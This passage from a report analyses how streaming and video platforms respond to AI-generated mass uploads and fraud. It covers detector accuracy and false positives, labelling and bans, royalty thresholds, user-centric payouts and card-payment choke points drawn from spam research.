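Deezer has acknowledged that some uploaders already use special tools to strip the AI traces from a file, but it expects later updates to catch those tracks, Houghton reports. It had also admitted in 2025 that its detector could recognise only certain generators, according to Michigan Public (2025).

### How accurate video detectors are

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* that a typical AI-video detector learns to recognise the particular generators in its training set, and that this is associated with poor results on others. They therefore altered the parts of each training video that revealed its generator but mattered little for telling real from fake. The resulting detector was 99.2% accurate on the ten generators in its training set and averaged 93.9% on 29 other sets of videos, compared with 89.5% for the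 best of eight rival detectors.

Accuracy varied widely by video generator. It was 95% on Google's Veo 3 but only 75% on OpenAI's Sora 2, when guessing would have scored 50%. If half the videos in the Sora 2 test were real, as Zhou and colleagues intended, the detector's scores imply that it caught about half of the Sora 2 videos and wrongly flagged about 2% of the real ones. At that rate, a platform would wrongly flag 20,000 of every million real videos.

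Ordinary compression lowered the detector's performance only a little, but deliberate attacks lowered it much more. Zhou and colleagues used a score that combines the share of AI videos caught with the share of flags that are right. The detector scored 93 out of 100 on unaltered videos and 50 to 58 on videos altered specifically to fool it. Ordinary uploaders don't have the access to a platform's detector that these attacks need, but they could try many edits and keep the ones that get through.

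Other results vary widely. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports 98.7% accuracy on familiar generators and 97.4% on new ones, where some rival methods did little better than guessing. In *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026), a detector scored 86% on one unfamiliar generator but did poorly on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. Each team chooses its own test videos, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

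Some detectors may also rely partly on the watermarks that generators stamp on their videos. *RobustSora* (2025) reports that ten detection models each caught 5 to 8 percentage points fewer AI videos after the researchers erased the watermarks. Anyone who uploads videos in bulk to earn money has a good reason to erase them too.

### False positives at scale

In April 2026 Deezer received about 75,000 AI tracks and 95,000 other tracks a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 95 of the human tracks daily, and the same rate across a catalogue of 100 million human tracks would flag 100,000. The table compares this with the rates that Ircam Amplify claims and that Liu and colleagues measured in their music tests:

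| False positive rate | Wrong flags a day | Wrong flags in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02%, Ircam Amplify's claimed maximum | 19 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100,000 |
| 2%, measured for Deezer's published method | 1,900 | 2 million |
| 9%, measured for Ircam Amplify | 8,550 | 9 million |

One or two employees could review the 95 mistaken flags a day if the service knew which they were, but they are mixed in with about 75,000 correct ones. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each track, checking all of them would take about 780 people working eight-hour days. In practice, a service has to wait for musicians to appeal, and some will not notice that anything has happened. One musician who lost music in DistroKid's October removals found out from a friend.

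The risk also adds up over a career. At a 0.1% error rate, a musician with 200 songs has about an 18% chance that the service will wrongly flag at least one of them, assuming errors fall at random. If errors are instead concentrated in a certain recording style, most musicians face a lower risk and a few will have many songs flagged.

Services know when each track arrived, so they can avoid many of these errors without a better detector by skipping tracks that came in before AI generators were good enough to matter. Nearly every flag among those older tracks would be wrong, and the results for pre-2010 music show how many wrong flags there could be.

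Platforms can also judge whole accounts instead of individual songs. If a detector catches 70% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, an account with 1,000 AI tracks would have about 700 flags, and one with 1,000 human tracks about ten. Even a mediocre detector can tell these two apart, and a person can check the doubtful cases because there are far fewer accounts than songs. This works best for mass uploaders and worst for accounts with a single song, which do little harm.

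### From labels to bans

A wrong label may cost a musician some listeners, while a wrong deletion costs the whole income from the song. The mildest measures can therefore tolerate the most errors. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's "Made With AI" label | Tags from labels and distributors | Listeners learn that the song used AI |
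| Spotify's AI Persona badge | The artist's own report, Spotify's checks or users' reports | Spotify stops recommending the songs unless a listener opts in |
| YouTube's voice matching | AI imitation of a participating singer | The singer can ask for removal |
| Spotify's spam removals | Signs of spam, such as duplicates | Spotify deletes the track |
| Tidal's ban | AI tags or Ircam Amplify's detector | Tidal rejects or deletes the track |

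Apple depends heavily on its suppliers and left them to check the unlabelled tracks that the *Guardian* found, Houghton reports. This protects honest musicians from Apple's mistakes, but Apple may not notice that a supplier has left out the tag until a journalist asks about it.

Spotify began accepting disclosures from AI artists on 11 August 2026 and planned to show the badges from mid-September (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*). It also looks for undeclared profiles with "photorealistic AI-generated identities", and artists can appeal. The badge is meant for cases such as the Velvet Sundown, a fake band that attracted many listeners in 2025 with AI pictures of its imaginary members. It may not apply to a mass uploader who releases background music under an abstract picture and a bland name, because that uploader doesn't claim to be human.

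Losing recommendations hurts uploaders who hope for real listeners, but not fraudsters who use bots. Labels have the same limitation. Deezer began labelling AI tracks in June 2025, and the number it receives each day has since more than quadrupled. One service's label matters little to uploaders whose songs also go to all the others.

YouTube's voice-matching tool, which Diab announced on 4 December, scans the platform for AI-generated singing that imitates artists who have signed up. It builds on a similar tool for faces and on Content ID, YouTube's long-standing system for finding copies of recordings. Each artist decides whether to request removal, which avoids the question of whether AI music is acceptable. Artists have the most to lose from imitations of themselves, but they may also welcome a good parody.

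Voice matching can't do much about mass uploads, because most of them don't imitate a particular artist. It also wouldn't necessarily have caught the fake Lathe of Heaven single, which deceived listeners through the band's name rather than the voice. False matches may become a problem as more artists join. If 10,000 singers signed up and each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 1% of all AI songs would be falsely matched to someone.

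Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks using a filter that looked for signs of spam, whether a person or AI made the track. Some reports treat this as a removal of AI music, and TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) calls all of the tracks AI-generated. TechSpot also puts uploads to Spotify at around 100,000 a day, or 37 million a year. If both numbers are right, the removals equal about two years of uploads, so Spotify must have deleted many older tracks too. Changing a track's pitch is much less likely to fool a spam filter than to fool an AI detector.

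Tidal's response is the most severe, a ban on wholly AI-generated recordings. From 9 December, distributors may not deliver them, and Tidal will reject any that arrive, including those that musicians upload directly. According to Houghton, Tidal will still allow songs that people make with AI tools for mixing or separating instruments, and human recordings of songs written by AI.

That line is sensible but hard for software to apply. Liu and colleagues' tests included human songs that a generator had remixed on the advice of professional musicians. ResNet18 flagged all of them as AI, and Ircam Amplify flagged about 60%. People can disagree about whether such a remix is wholly AI-generated, since a person wrote the tune and the generator produced all the sound, but the detector's result would still determine the musician's income.

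### The leaked study of missing labels

The major-label study seen by the *Guardian* in December found labelling gaps at all five services it compared, including Tidal. Songs by AI acts such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue were labelled on some services but not others. Deezer was probably the most consistent because it runs its own detector on everything it receives.

According to Houghton, Spotify told the newspaper that it labels AI personas only when listeners might mistake them for people. This policy explains some of the missing labels, since Spotify's badge applies to the artist and Deezer's label applies to the song. It doesn't explain why the acts that presented themselves as human had no badge.

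The record label behind the study, which the *Guardian* didn't name, has an interest in making the services look lax. But anyone can repeat the comparison. In *label the slop*, a Music Business Worldwide writer describes hearing a song in a British clothes shop, identifying the artist as Sunlashed, and finding an AI label on Deezer but none on Spotify, Apple Music or Amazon Music.

Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the *Guardian* that the services rely too much on uploaders to admit they used AI.

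### When honest disclosure pays

The disclosure model by Wu and colleagues shows why many uploaders would rather not disclose that they used AI. In the model, a human-made item has a value of 1 and costs c to make, while an AI item has a value of v and costs δc, where δ is less than 1. The platform keeps a share r. If the audience knows that an item is AI-generated, it values the item at fv, where f varies between creators from 0 (the audience rejects AI) to 1 (the audience doesn't care).

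The platform's detector is right with probability β. A creator who hides AI use and gets caught pays a penalty p and also loses trust, which multiplies the item's remaining value by k. The three choices earn:

- Human-made: (1 − r) − c
- AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc
- AI, hidden: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Disclosure is more profitable than hiding only if f exceeds [(1 − β)v − βp] ÷ [(1 − βk)v]. Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with β = 0.6, k = 0.8, r = 0.3 and c = 0.5. With those values and no penalty, creators disclose only if their audience would still give a labelled AI item at least 77% of its value.

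Suppose also that AI halves the cost of an item and matches human quality (δ = 0.5 and v = 1). With no penalty, about 26% of creators would use AI and hide it, and 23% would use it and say so. A penalty of 0.11, or 11% of an item's value, is enough to end the hiding. The table compares that outcome with a platform that has no disclosure rule and simply labels whatever its detector catches:

| | No disclosure rule | Disclosure rule with a penalty of 0.11 |
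|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 60% | 36% |
| All items that are AI but have no label | 24% | none |
| Platform's income | 0.268 | 0.281 |
| Creators' total profit | 0.274 | 0.245 |

The platform gains about 5% and creators lose about 11%. With the same cost saving, the rule benefits the platform as long as an AI item is worth between about 64% and 136% of a human one. If AI saves only a tenth of the cost, that range narrows to 93% to 107%. When AI quality is high, the platform earns less with a more accurate detector.

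The model leaves out some of the harm because it assumes that human creators whom the detector wrongly flags can always clear their names at no cost, even though the detector in the example is wrong 40% of the time. That assumption does not seem to fit the experience of the musicians who lost songs on DistroKid. A rule that is profitable for a platform in this model might therefore do more damage than the model shows.

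The inequality is most useful for services that treat AI songs harshly. If a service pays nothing for a song that the uploader declares as AI, f is zero, and honesty pays only if p is greater than v(1 − β) ÷ β:

| Share of hidden AI songs that the detector catches | Penalty needed for each dollar a hidden song would earn |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 71%, measured for Ircam Amplify | 41 cents |
| 90% | 11 cents |
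| 99% | 1 cent |

Under its ban, Tidal rejects every song that the uploader tags as AI, but it rejects an untagged AI song only if Ircam Amplify detects it. Unless Tidal also punishes false declarations, uploaders are never worse off for leaving out the tag. The same problem exists, in a weaker form, wherever labelled content loses recommendations or royalties.

A service can encourage uploaders to disclose AI songs by letting declared songs earn some money, as YouTube does with advertising. It can also penalize uploaders who hide them, but only by as much as it can collect. Suppose an uploader hides 1,000 AI songs that would each earn a dollar, and the detector catches 90% of them. The other 100 songs still earn $100, so the service has to take more than $100 from the uploader to make hiding them unprofitable. Closing a $25 distributor account doesn't take enough, but withholding the account's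 unpaid royalties might.

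## Withholding royalties and advertising money

Closing an uploader's account costs them a small subscription, but withholding payment removes their reason for uploading. Pharmacies advertised through email spam needed a bank to collect customers' card payments. With mass-uploaded songs or videos, listeners and advertisers pay the platform, which later sends the uploader a share. Withholding that share is therefore the closest equivalent to cutting off a pharmacy's bank, and the platform can do it without persuading anyone else to act.

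This affects only uploads that the platform pays for. Someone who uses AI videos to send viewers to a shop collects the money elsewhere. An uploader can also earn from several services at once, so the effect depends on how much of the total income disappears. If the services that stop paying supplied a share s of it, the break-even number of plays rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). For the earlier example of 10,000 songs that cost $175 to make and distribute, the results are:

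| Share of income lost | Plays needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 58,000 |
| 5% | 61,000 |
| 50% | 117,000 |
| 90% | 583,000 |
| All | never |

Even losing half the income only doubles a very low threshold, from about six plays a song to twelve.

### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays

At the end of 2023 Spotify introduced a rule that a track earns no recording royalties unless it gets at least 1,000 plays in 12 months. Spotify has said the rule helps keep AI-generated tracks from earning money, according to Flynn. The rule covers only recording royalties, so an uploader who is also registered as the songwriter could presumably still collect royalties for the composition.

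The rule hurts uploaders who hope for a few plays on each of many songs. In the example, 58,000 plays spread evenly over 10,000 songs would earn nothing from Spotify. The same plays would qualify for royalties if they were concentrated on 58 songs with 1,000 plays each.

Fraudsters can adapt more easily, because 1,000 plays a year is fewer than three a day. Michael Smith's bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023. At that rate, 500,000 songs would each get about 1,900 plays a year. If he had divided the plays equally among four services, each song would have had about 485 a year on Spotify, and he would have earned nothing there. He could have avoided this by using no more than about 243,000 songs on Spotify. The rule only loosely limits how thinly a fraudster can spread fake plays.

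The 1,000-play minimum for royalties also creates a new reason to cheat. A musician whose song has 900 plays could buy another 100 for 10 cents and collect about $3. Before the rule, the same 100 plays would have earned 30 cents.

The minimum has not stopped the growth in uploads. While it was in force, Deezer's daily count of AI tracks rose from 10,000 to 90,000. Other services were still paying, and many uploaders may not have been hoping to earn much.

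YouTube applies its minimum for paid creators to the whole channel, so ten thousand clips with ten views each count as 100,000 views. This does little against uploaders who spread views across many videos, but it makes a closed account harder to replace because a new channel has to qualify from the beginning. Spotify applies its minimum to each song, so songs with few plays earn nothing, but a new account can earn as soon as one of its songs reaches 1,000 plays.

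### What the minimum costs small musicians

Hypebot's *Spotify Responds* reports that about 175.5 million tracks, or 87% of those on Spotify, fall below the threshold. *Rethinking Royalties* (2023), from the British copyright research centre CREATe, reports Spotify's claim that tracks above the threshold get 99.5% of plays. Both figures can be right because most of the catalogue is hardly ever played.

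Tony van Veen, chief executive of the CD manufacturer Disc Makers, used Luminate's data to estimate that Spotify's 1,000-stream rule cost independent musicians $46.9 million in 2024, according to RouteNote's *How has Spotify’s 1,000-stream threshold affected indie artists?* That is 27 cents for each of 175.5 million tracks. It would be 0.5% of a total payout of about $9.4 billion, which is plausible for Spotify given that YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in a year.

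At 0.3 cents a play, a musician loses at most about $3 a year per track, but the total depends on how plays are spread across tracks. A composer with 200 recordings that each get 500 plays a year loses $300, while a musician who gets the same 100,000 plays on a single recording loses nothing. The rule affects that composer in the same way as a mass uploader, because both have a lot of music that few people hear.

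Most of the tracks below the threshold must be human-made, because Van Veen's estimate is for 2024 and Deezer tagged only 13.4 million AI tracks in all of 2025.

Castle (2025), who writes about musicians' rights, argues that Spotify's 1,000-stream rule falls hardest on independent musicians and small rights holders, while Spotify still profits from having their songs. Spotify says critics have misunderstood the rule, and that it makes the system fairer and more efficient without reducing total payouts, according to RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks*.

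Castle is right about the direction of the transfer. The royalty pool stays the same size, so the withheld money goes to tracks above the threshold in proportion to their plays. With a $100 million pool, about $500,000 would go to those tracks, and a label with a quarter of their plays would get about $125,000.

It is less clear whether the transfer does much good. In CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), the law lecturer Amy Thomas doubted that losing such small amounts would disproportionately harm small artists, but she also couldn't see why the payments were a serious drain on Spotify. Another contributor thought rights holders in general would benefit from an end to tiny payments that cost money to process. That is a reasonable administrative argument, but the rule is a crude defence against AI uploads, because most of the money it takes comes from people who have done nothing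 wrong.

### Refusing to pay for fake plays

A service can also keep a song available but withhold royalties for the plays it judges to be fake. Deezer excludes these plays before it divides the royalty pool, whether the song is human-made or AI-generated. It judged 8% of all plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks.

AI tracks had only 1% to 3% of plays, so these figures imply that AI music accounted for roughly 11% to 32% of the fraud Deezer caught. A service that stopped paying for AI tracks but didn't look for fake plays would therefore miss most streaming fraud.

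Alexis Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, said the company had shown it was possible to reduce AI-related fraud and payment dilution "to a minimum", according to VICE. This may be true of the fraud that Deezer detects, but outsiders cannot count the fraudulent plays it misses.

Deezer also concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, but its figures don't establish this because they describe plays rather than uploaders. If most AI tracks on Deezer have no plays, as on Tidal, a few people with bots could account for most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists account for most of the uploads. Discarding fake plays would stop the bot users from earning but wouldn't affect the hobbyists.

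In July 2026 Deezer said that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. The second rule reduces clutter, but an uploader could avoid it by buying two plays a year for each song. For 10,000 songs, that would cost $20 a year at 0.1 cents a play, although Deezer might detect the bought plays and delete the songs for fraud.

Wrongly withholding payment does less harm than mistakes with most other controls. If Deezer wrongly discards 50 real plays, the musician loses about 15 cents and the song stays available. The risk is greater for musicians whose fans listen in unusual ways, such as playing one album all night.

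### Paying later

A delay between plays and payment gives a service time to find fraud while it still has the money. If a fraudster has a 5% chance of being caught each month and loses all unpaid royalties when caught, a one-month delay takes away 5% of the fraudster's income on average. A six-month delay takes away 26%, because the chance of going six months without being caught is about 74% (0.95 to the sixth power).

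An honest musician whose royalties are withheld eventually receives all of them. If money now is worth 6% a year more than money later, a six-month delay costs the musician about 3% of the amount withheld, though it may do much more harm if the musician needs the money for rent.

Smith earned about $110,000 a month in 2019, so a six-month payment delay would have left about $660,000 that could still be withheld. He would also have needed more money to start. At his later average of about $27,000 a month, he would have spent roughly $160,000 on bot accounts before the first royalties arrived.

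Delaying payment helps only if someone investigates in the meantime and then acts, and Smith's income continued for years after the first warnings. Companies can also withhold money wrongly, as DistroKid did with Josh Sahunta's royalties.

### Excluding fully AI-generated music

Tidal was the first of the services discussed here to refuse royalties for a whole class of music. Its rule against paying for wholly AI-generated tracks took effect on 15 July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Giella reports that the uploads continued and Tidal turned to a ban.

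Tidal's rule is a weak test of whether withholding money deters uploads, because uploaders save nothing by leaving out one service and Tidal probably supplies only a small part of their income. The rule may still have protected Tidal's own royalty pool well.

YouTube's exclusion should be a better test, because YouTube pays out far more. Diab announced on 4 December that the company had begun removing fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. Uploaders can still earn advertising money on YouTube and royalties from services that have not excluded AI music, including Spotify for songs above the minimum.

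The loss on YouTube depends on how much of an uploader's income there comes from paying subscribers. If they supply 30% of it, losing that income raises the number of YouTube plays needed to break even by 43%. A fraudster whose bots use paid accounts loses all the income from those accounts, while a channel with mostly non-paying viewers loses little.

An uploader can also try to make a song count as AI-assisted. Constantin reports that musicians who use AI to help write or produce their songs keep their subscription royalties, and that YouTube identifies fully AI tracks through its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks. Diab told Flynn that musicians shouldn't lose revenue or recommendations for using Lyria or another AI tool for assistance. If adding a human part takes one minute of paid work per song, the break-even point rises from six plays per song to 89, as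 in the earlier example. The rule would then work like a modest fee, unless the uploader can fake the human part with software.

A song excluded by mistake loses all the income that the rule covers. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks. At that rate, a service would wrongly exclude fewer than ten of the 95,000 other tracks that Deezer received each day in April. Researchers measured a much higher false positive rate for Deezer's published method. To reduce errors, Deezer tags albums as AI-generated rather than single tracks, which should help musicians who release albums more than those who release one song at a time.

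The exclusion is also arguably unfair to some listeners. Diab's announcement says that subscription money should benefit the people who make the music, but a subscriber who deliberately listens to AI songs now pays musicians they never play. The exclusion is therefore easiest to defend for AI songs that nobody chose to play.

YouTube's new voice-matching tool could also help redirect money from imitators to the artists they imitate. Content ID lets rights holders earn from videos that use their recordings, but artists can't yet earn from AI imitations of their voices, Flynn reports. If they could, they would have a financial reason to look for imitations, and the imitator would lose the money even when the artist chose to keep the song online.

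### Dividing the money listener by listener

Bot accounts are profitable partly because most services divide royalties pro rata. Each play earns the same amount, so an account that plays a song all day directs far more money to that song than the account's owner paid the service.

The alternative is to divide each subscriber's money among only the songs that this subscriber played. To compare the two, suppose that 1,000 people each pay $5 a month and play 1,000 songs. A fraudster adds one bot account, also at $5, which plays the fraudster's own songs 20,000 times. The service puts 70% of each fee, or $3.50, into royalties:

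| | Pro rata | Divided by each user's listening |
|---|---|---|
| Total royalties | $3,503.50 | $3,503.50 |
| Paid for one real person's play | 0.343 cents | 0.35 cents |
| Paid to the fraudster | $68.70 | $3.50 |
| Fraudster's result after the $5 fee | gain of $63.70 | loss of $1.50 |
| Paid to honest musicians | $3,434.80 | $3,500.00 |

Under pro rata division, the bot earns back its subscription fee after about 1,430 plays a month. Under user-centric division it never does, because the songs it plays can receive at most the 70% of its fee that goes into royalties.

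A fraudster can still keep the $3.50 by paying for the account with a stolen card, or divert part of a real person's money by taking over their account. Free accounts are a bigger problem. If advertisements shown to a free account bring in 20 cents a month for royalties, a bot can collect all of it, so a fraudster who paid 12 cents to pass a text-message check would recover that in the first month. Fraudsters under this system would need many accounts instead of many plays, so identity checks and limits on new accounts would matter more.

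A service could instead keep pro rata division but cap the plays it counts for each account. In the example, the cap would have to be below about 1,430 plays a month. Someone who listens to three-minute songs for two and a half hours a day would exceed that, so the cap would reduce payments to the favourite musicians of the most devoted listeners.

Dividing the money by listener also moves income between honest musicians. Someone who plays one band ten times in a month and nothing else would give that band $3.50 instead of about 3.5 cents. Musicians whose fans listen all day would earn less. Labels that expect to lose have a reason to oppose the change, even if it would reduce fraud. The change also would not stop AI songs with real listeners from earning royalties.

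### A bonus that needs no detector

A platform could pay more for the kind of work that AI does badly, instead of taking money away from AI work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes that a platform pay a fixed bonus, on top of the normal payout, for any item whose income reaches a threshold. The platform doesn't need to know how the item was made.

In Chaimanowong's model, people's tastes vary within one subject, for example in pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Some want a particular breed, others a particular style. Each creator can make one item by hand, at a cost c, that matches the creator's own taste. Or the creator can use AI for free, but then the result is a random draw from whatever the generator tends to produce. An item of type y earns

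(1 − γ) × (p(y) ÷ q(y))^α

where γ is the platform's share, p(y) is how many people want that type, q(y) is how much of it the platform carries, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises income. If supply matched tastes exactly, every item would earn 1 − γ.

AI generators produce too much of some types of work and too little of others relative to people's tastes, so the neglected types earn more per item. A person who shares a neglected taste can serve it reliably, while someone using AI does so only by luck. This bonus therefore raises the expected income from human work more than from AI work, although an AI item that happens to fill a gap also collects it.

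Chaimanowong simulated a platform that keeps 90% of revenue, with a human item costing 0.1 to make. Profits in the table are the platform's, after it has paid the bonuses. For the one-round test the generator was poorly trained. In the ten-round test it had more training and learned afresh each round from what was on the platform:

| Threshold and bonus | Profit in one round | Total profit over ten rounds |
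|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.781 | 7.602 |
| Income of 0.110, bonus of 0.150 | 0.806 | 8.163 |
| Income of 0.105, bonus of 0.150 | 0.789 | 8.191 |
| Income of 0.101, bonus of 0.200 | – | 7.759 |

Without a bonus, essentially all the content on the platform in the first test was AI-generated. Over ten rounds, the content drifted towards a middle type that few people wanted. The best bonus raised profit by about 3% in one round and 8% over ten. That bonus was larger than the 0.1 an item would normally earn, so the scheme is expensive and pays for itself only by keeping the audience interested.

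The case for a bonus weakens as generators improve. In a simpler example, Chaimanowong divides the audience into two halves, one of which the generator serves badly. The platform profits from paying a bonus when the generator gives that half 20% or 30% of its proper share of content. At 40%, the platform does best to pay no bonus and let everyone use AI.

The more serious difficulty is the assumption that each creator makes at most one item. A mass uploader could publish 10,000 random items and, if one in 100 filled a gap, collect 100 bonuses at almost no cost. The uploader could continue until the uploads had filled the gaps and pushed incomes there below the threshold. A fraudster could also use bots to lift items just over the threshold, as with Spotify's minimum, but for a larger reward. The platform wouldn't need to detect AI, but it would still need limits per person and a way to find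 fake plays.

### Advertisers who stop paying

The same arithmetic applies to websites that exist only to carry advertisements. The owner fills a site with cheap text, which AI can now write, buys visitors through links on social networks, and shows each visitor as many advertisements as possible. Suppose a visitor costs 2 cents and sees advertisements worth 3 cents. The owner makes 1 cent per visitor, and loses money once advertisers withdraw more than a third of their spending.

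An ad-funded site that buys its visitors is more fragile than a catalogue of AI songs that earns royalties from real listeners. The song uploader has already paid nearly all the costs and can profit from whatever income remains, while the site owner has to keep paying for visitors. Losing only some of its advertisers can therefore close the site. Sites that get free visitors from search engines would survive the same loss.

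Advertisers have a stronger reason to act than a streaming service with a shared royalty pool, because the wasted money is their own. But they often buy through exchanges and agencies, which may earn a fee on each sale, and advertisers may not know where their ads appear. When some advertisers leave, ad prices fall, which may attract others who care less about where their ads run.

If an advertiser blocks a list of known bad sites, an owner can move the same pages to a new address. The advertiser can avoid this by buying only from a list of approved sites, but small honest publishers then also lose the income until someone checks and approves them.

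## Banks and payment processors

Some mass uploaders make money directly from customers instead of relying on platform payouts, either by using AI videos to advertise a shop or by selling the synthetic media itself. Customers pay by card, so the money has to pass through a bank that has agreed to take card payments for the seller. Researchers have measured what happens when that bank closes the seller's account.

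### The route of a card payment

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), a study of the businesses behind spam, describes a purchase the researchers made through a spam email. A botnet called Grum sent the email, which advertised Viagra, on 27 October 2010. It linked to a shop called Pharmacy Express, whose domain name came from a Russian registrar and whose web server was in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the order arrived from Chennai in India.

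A typical card payment involves at least five parties. The buyer gives a card number to the merchant, who passes it to the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank checks the buyer's funds and some facts about the sale, including a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business, and approves or refuses the payment. The money moves later, typically within a day or so, to the acquiring bank and then to the merchant. Many merchants deal only with a payment processor, a company that connects them to an acquiring bank.

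If a buyer successfully disputes a charge, the acquiring bank has to refund the money (a chargeback) and then recover it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the bank bears the loss. Card networks can also fine the acquiring bank for a merchant's misconduct, and the bank normally passes the fine on to the processor or the merchant. In the worst case, a network can stop a bank or processor from opening merchant accounts.

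Banks charge risky merchants more to cover these losses. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) reports that an ordinary shop may pay less than 2% of each sale, while an online pharmacy may pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly withhold another 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If a complaint leads to the account being closed, the merchant can lose all the withheld money.

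### Three banks behind 95% of the spam

Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. The addresses came from seven feeds supplied by anti-spam companies and other partners, and from bots they ran in their own laboratory. Their software visited about 15 million of the addresses, loaded over 6 million pages and grouped those that looked alike. This let them trace 69,002 domains to 45 affiliate programmes, whose shops sold pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods or pirated software.

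To find the banks, the researchers tried to buy something from each major programme. They used a new prepaid Visa card for every order, and the card issuer told them which bank had requested each payment. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 received a bank's approval, and these involved only 13 acquiring banks. Three of the banks served the programmes responsible for more than 95% of the spam.

The shops' other suppliers were also fairly concentrated, but much easier to replace:

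| What the shop needed | Largest suppliers' share of the spam | Getting a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar, almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
| Web server | One Romanian company, just over 10% | From $30 a month, or $5 to $200 for 1,000 hijacked computers |
| Bank for card payments | Three banks, over 95% | Days or weeks, plus fees and background checks |

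The 95% figure assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true in all but two cases. It also counts only the banks that sellers were using, and others may have been willing to take them. Over the next four months, most programmes that changed banks moved to another of the 13, and only one new bank appeared. But McCoy and colleagues found 30 acquiring banks when they bought from 40 pharmacy and software programmes over two years, though five of the banks handled only one or two purchases. Sellers therefore had more banks available than the first study suggested, but still very few compared with web hosts.

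Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain online payments to the acquiring banks that served spammers. A few test purchases could identify a seller's new bank faster than the seller could open another account. American banks had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way. The plan would have needed accurate merchant category codes to separate pharmacy sales from everything else that a bank's customers sold.

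### Complaints that closed accounts

Brand owners bought goods from shops that were counterfeiting their products and sent the evidence to the card network. The network identified the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. Visa had also tightened its rules in June 2011 by classing online pharmacies as high-risk, raising its fines, and requiring banks that signed up such merchants to have $100 million in capital.

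McCoy and colleagues made 429 successful purchases over the two years, and obtained details of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, had accounts in Mauritius and Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011, and both fell out of use within two months. PharmCash opened new accounts at the same banks, lost them after more complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

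The next table shows what happened when the researchers tried to buy again after an account went out of use. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

| Result of later purchases | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, pharmacies (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
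| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the table is much weaker evidence that complaints put them out of business. Pharmacies that received complaints were no more likely to stop selling than those that lost an account for other reasons. Software sellers that received complaints were about twice as likely to stop, but with only 16 accounts the difference could be due to chance. Some purchases may also have failed because the shop had learned to recognise test buyers.

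Better evidence about software comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large company pursued every programme and complained about each new account. A pharmacy affiliate also wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm", even though drug companies' complaints covered fewer programmes.

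Even a successful move to a new bank was expensive, because the old bank could keep the money it was holding. The three programmes in *PharmaLeaks* together took in more than $40 million a year. If their banks held back 10% for 180 days, the banks would have been holding about $2 million at any time. McCoy and colleagues say that the loss often exceeded $1 million, whereas a seller could replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars.

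### How the sellers adapted

Most of the countermeasures also cost the sellers money. To keep out test buyers, 14 pharmacy programmes phoned customers before accepting an order. Others asked for a driving licence, a photograph of the card or a prescription. After one programme started requiring identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programmes accepted only returning customers, who had made up about 30% of sales at the pharmacies in an earlier study.

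Other sellers exploited the rule that only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Two software programmes removed the complaining company's products and went on selling everyone else's, and their banks let them keep their accounts. Several pharmacies similarly replaced Viagra with sildenafil citrate, the drug's generic name, although fewer American customers would recognise it.

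Sellers also lied about what they sold. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the right merchant category code. Two years later, about 70% had a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop. If issuing banks had blocked payments by code, as Levchenko and colleagues had proposed, most pharmacy sales would have got through. One software seller used the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These accounts didn't last as long as ordinary ones, because they broke the card networks' rules whatever the seller sold, and many banks closed them as soon as they found out.

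A few sellers tried Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin. According to every account McCoy and colleagues found, PayPal and Bitcoin didn't work for the software sellers.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

Small sellers may not have their own merchant account to lose. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) studied booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Subscriptions usually cost $10 to $300 a month. One booter, Asylum Stresser, took in about $2,000 a month, while a high-risk merchant account cost $25,000 to $50,000 to set up. Asylum received 99.4% of its income through PayPal.

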